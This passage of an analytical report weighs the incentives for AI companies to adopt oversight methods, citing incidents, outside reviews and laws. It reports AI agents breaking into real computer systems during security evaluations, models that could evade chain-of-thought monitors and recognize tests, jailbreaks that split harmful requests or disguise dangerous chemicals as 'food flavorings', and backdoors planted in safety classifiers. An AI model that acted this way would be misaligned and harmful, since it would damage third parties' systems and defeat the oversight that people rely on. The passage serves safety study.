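Companies may adopt only the profitable part of each approach. They could use a critic to improve training but never run a debate on a finished model's answers. They could use elicitation to save on labels without paying to find out whether the model answers truthfully when nobody can check. They could use interpretability to fix faults that customers notice but spend little on looking for hidden motives. Every technique that makes models more capable also makes the neglected parts matter sooner.

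Some of what companies do doesn't fit this objection. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorized actions annoys customers, and Anthropic audits its models for motives that no customer has complained about. Profitable work can also fund equipment that the unprofitable work needs. A company that already copies activations out of its serving system to detect misuse can add a probe for deception with almost no extra compute. But it would still have to develop a probe that works, and the market provides little reward for doing so.

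Companies can also justify compute-heavy methods for work they don't sell. Leike argues that a high overhead matters less for an AI system doing alignment research because it isn't competing for customers. If such research takes 1% of the compute for developing a new model, an overhead of 1,000% raises its share to only 11%. On the same assumption, debating every answer from these research agents would raise the share to 1.6%. Reading 50 tokens of every 2,000-token answer with a natural language autoencoder would raise it to between 7% and 14%. That share is high but not absurd, while the same overhead would be absurd for a commercial chatbot.

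Leike attaches two conditions to this. Delay still matters, because developers would have to slow down or pause if research fell behind. Overheads also compound if each new generation of models carries a higher overhead than the last. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that errors by research agents could affect every later model, so the more expensive methods may do the most good in this internal work, where developers may also be able to afford them.

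### Incidents, outside reviews and laws

In response to incidents, companies have accepted delays that competition would normally rule out. During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, agents running on OpenAI models compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for longer, and restarted one large reinforcement learning run only on 28 August. In an August statement, OpenAI said many other training and evaluation jobs would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard, and that safety and alignment work would move to the new systems first.

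These decisions show that a company will sometimes give up weeks of progress for safety, but they did not particularly favour elicitation, debate or interpretability. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems, expand its monitoring and strengthen alignment training. After an incident like this, a company wants something that can stop a harmful action quickly. A live monitor can do that, whereas audits and better training labels can't, though both may be useful for preventing the next incident.

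Chain-of-thought monitoring currently benefits most from this demand, but that may not last. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning. The evidence so far comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade the monitors, and the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If written reasoning becomes less reliable, developers will need another way to learn what a model is doing, and activations are the obvious candidate. That need may do more to promote interpretability than any current rule or review.

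Outside reviews also put pressure on companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

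That reasoning relies little on any oversight method, and it will stop working as the models improve. Anthropic will then need stronger support for the rest of its argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly because of how the company trained its models and partly because of what its alignment assessment found. The report also relies on offline monitoring, code review and classifiers that block actions to limit the harm if the models are misaligned. Debate or elicitation could strengthen the argument about training by improving that training, while interpretability could strengthen the assessment and the monitoring. If a reviewer asks for a convincing overall case, the company can therefore choose the cheapest way to make one.

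A worse risk assessment also doesn't have to delay a product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 even as it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It raised the estimate because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

Reviewers can reward a method only if the company lets them inspect its results. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could judge the argument but not run their own probes. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a second review. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section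 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence about the speed-up, saying it could help competitors.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders are ready to audit anything of this kind. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If regulators or reviewers rewarded benchmark scores, companies would have a reason to train for them. Evidence from activations might be harder to game, at least until developers trained against it too. But a standard based on activations would require agreement on what a probe's reading or an autoencoder's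 description proves, which researchers still dispute.

Laws have so far let companies choose their methods. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company can write such a framework around the methods it already uses. Requirements for independent audits are still taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress, according to Mother Jones.

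Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that is a variation on the Frontier Act, another proposal for regulating the most advanced models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* judges the draft stronger than that act in some ways and weaker in others, and objects that it would override much state law. The critic Amodei replied to says it would also make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. This matters for the choice of method because the more easily a government could withhold approval, the more reason companies would have to invest in evidence they can show before release, which would favour audits and therefore interpretability. A law that made developers pay for the harm their models cause would instead favour live monitoring, which can stop the harm.

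### Widely used and still inadequate

Adoption shows that a method is affordable and useful for something, but not that it can oversee a model whose answers people can't check. The best example is probes, which all three companies use to detect misuse, though there is still little evidence that probes can detect deception. A company could monitor all its traffic and report very few successful attacks, yet know little more than before about whether its model is honest.

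Even for misuse, companies have relied on safeguards that later turned out to have gaps. In tests, Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, for example by scattering it through the functions of a program, and have the model put them together. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Some of these attacks made the model much less capable, lowering its score on one science benchmark from 74% to as low as 32%, but Anthropic expects attackers to find versions that reduce its capabilities less. Its newer system reads each answer together with the request, partly to counter these attacks.

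Attackers can also target the safeguards. Anthropic has studied how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a constitutional classifier by tampering with its training data, and when red-teamers would fail to notice it. If a company relied on one classifier for all its traffic, a single backdoor would expose all of it.

Good results before release are limited evidence too. OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The company advises readers to weigh the results against the failures that remain, the signs that the model recognizes tests, and the limits of monitoring. Astra's perfect record in the hacking test should therefore count for less than it seems to.

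Large-scale monitoring can also miss incidents. Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

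The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that it flagged. Like using probes as a first filter, this saves compute because Claude reads only 2% of the transcripts. It also has the same weakness, since the second stage can't catch what the first one misses. The larger search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.
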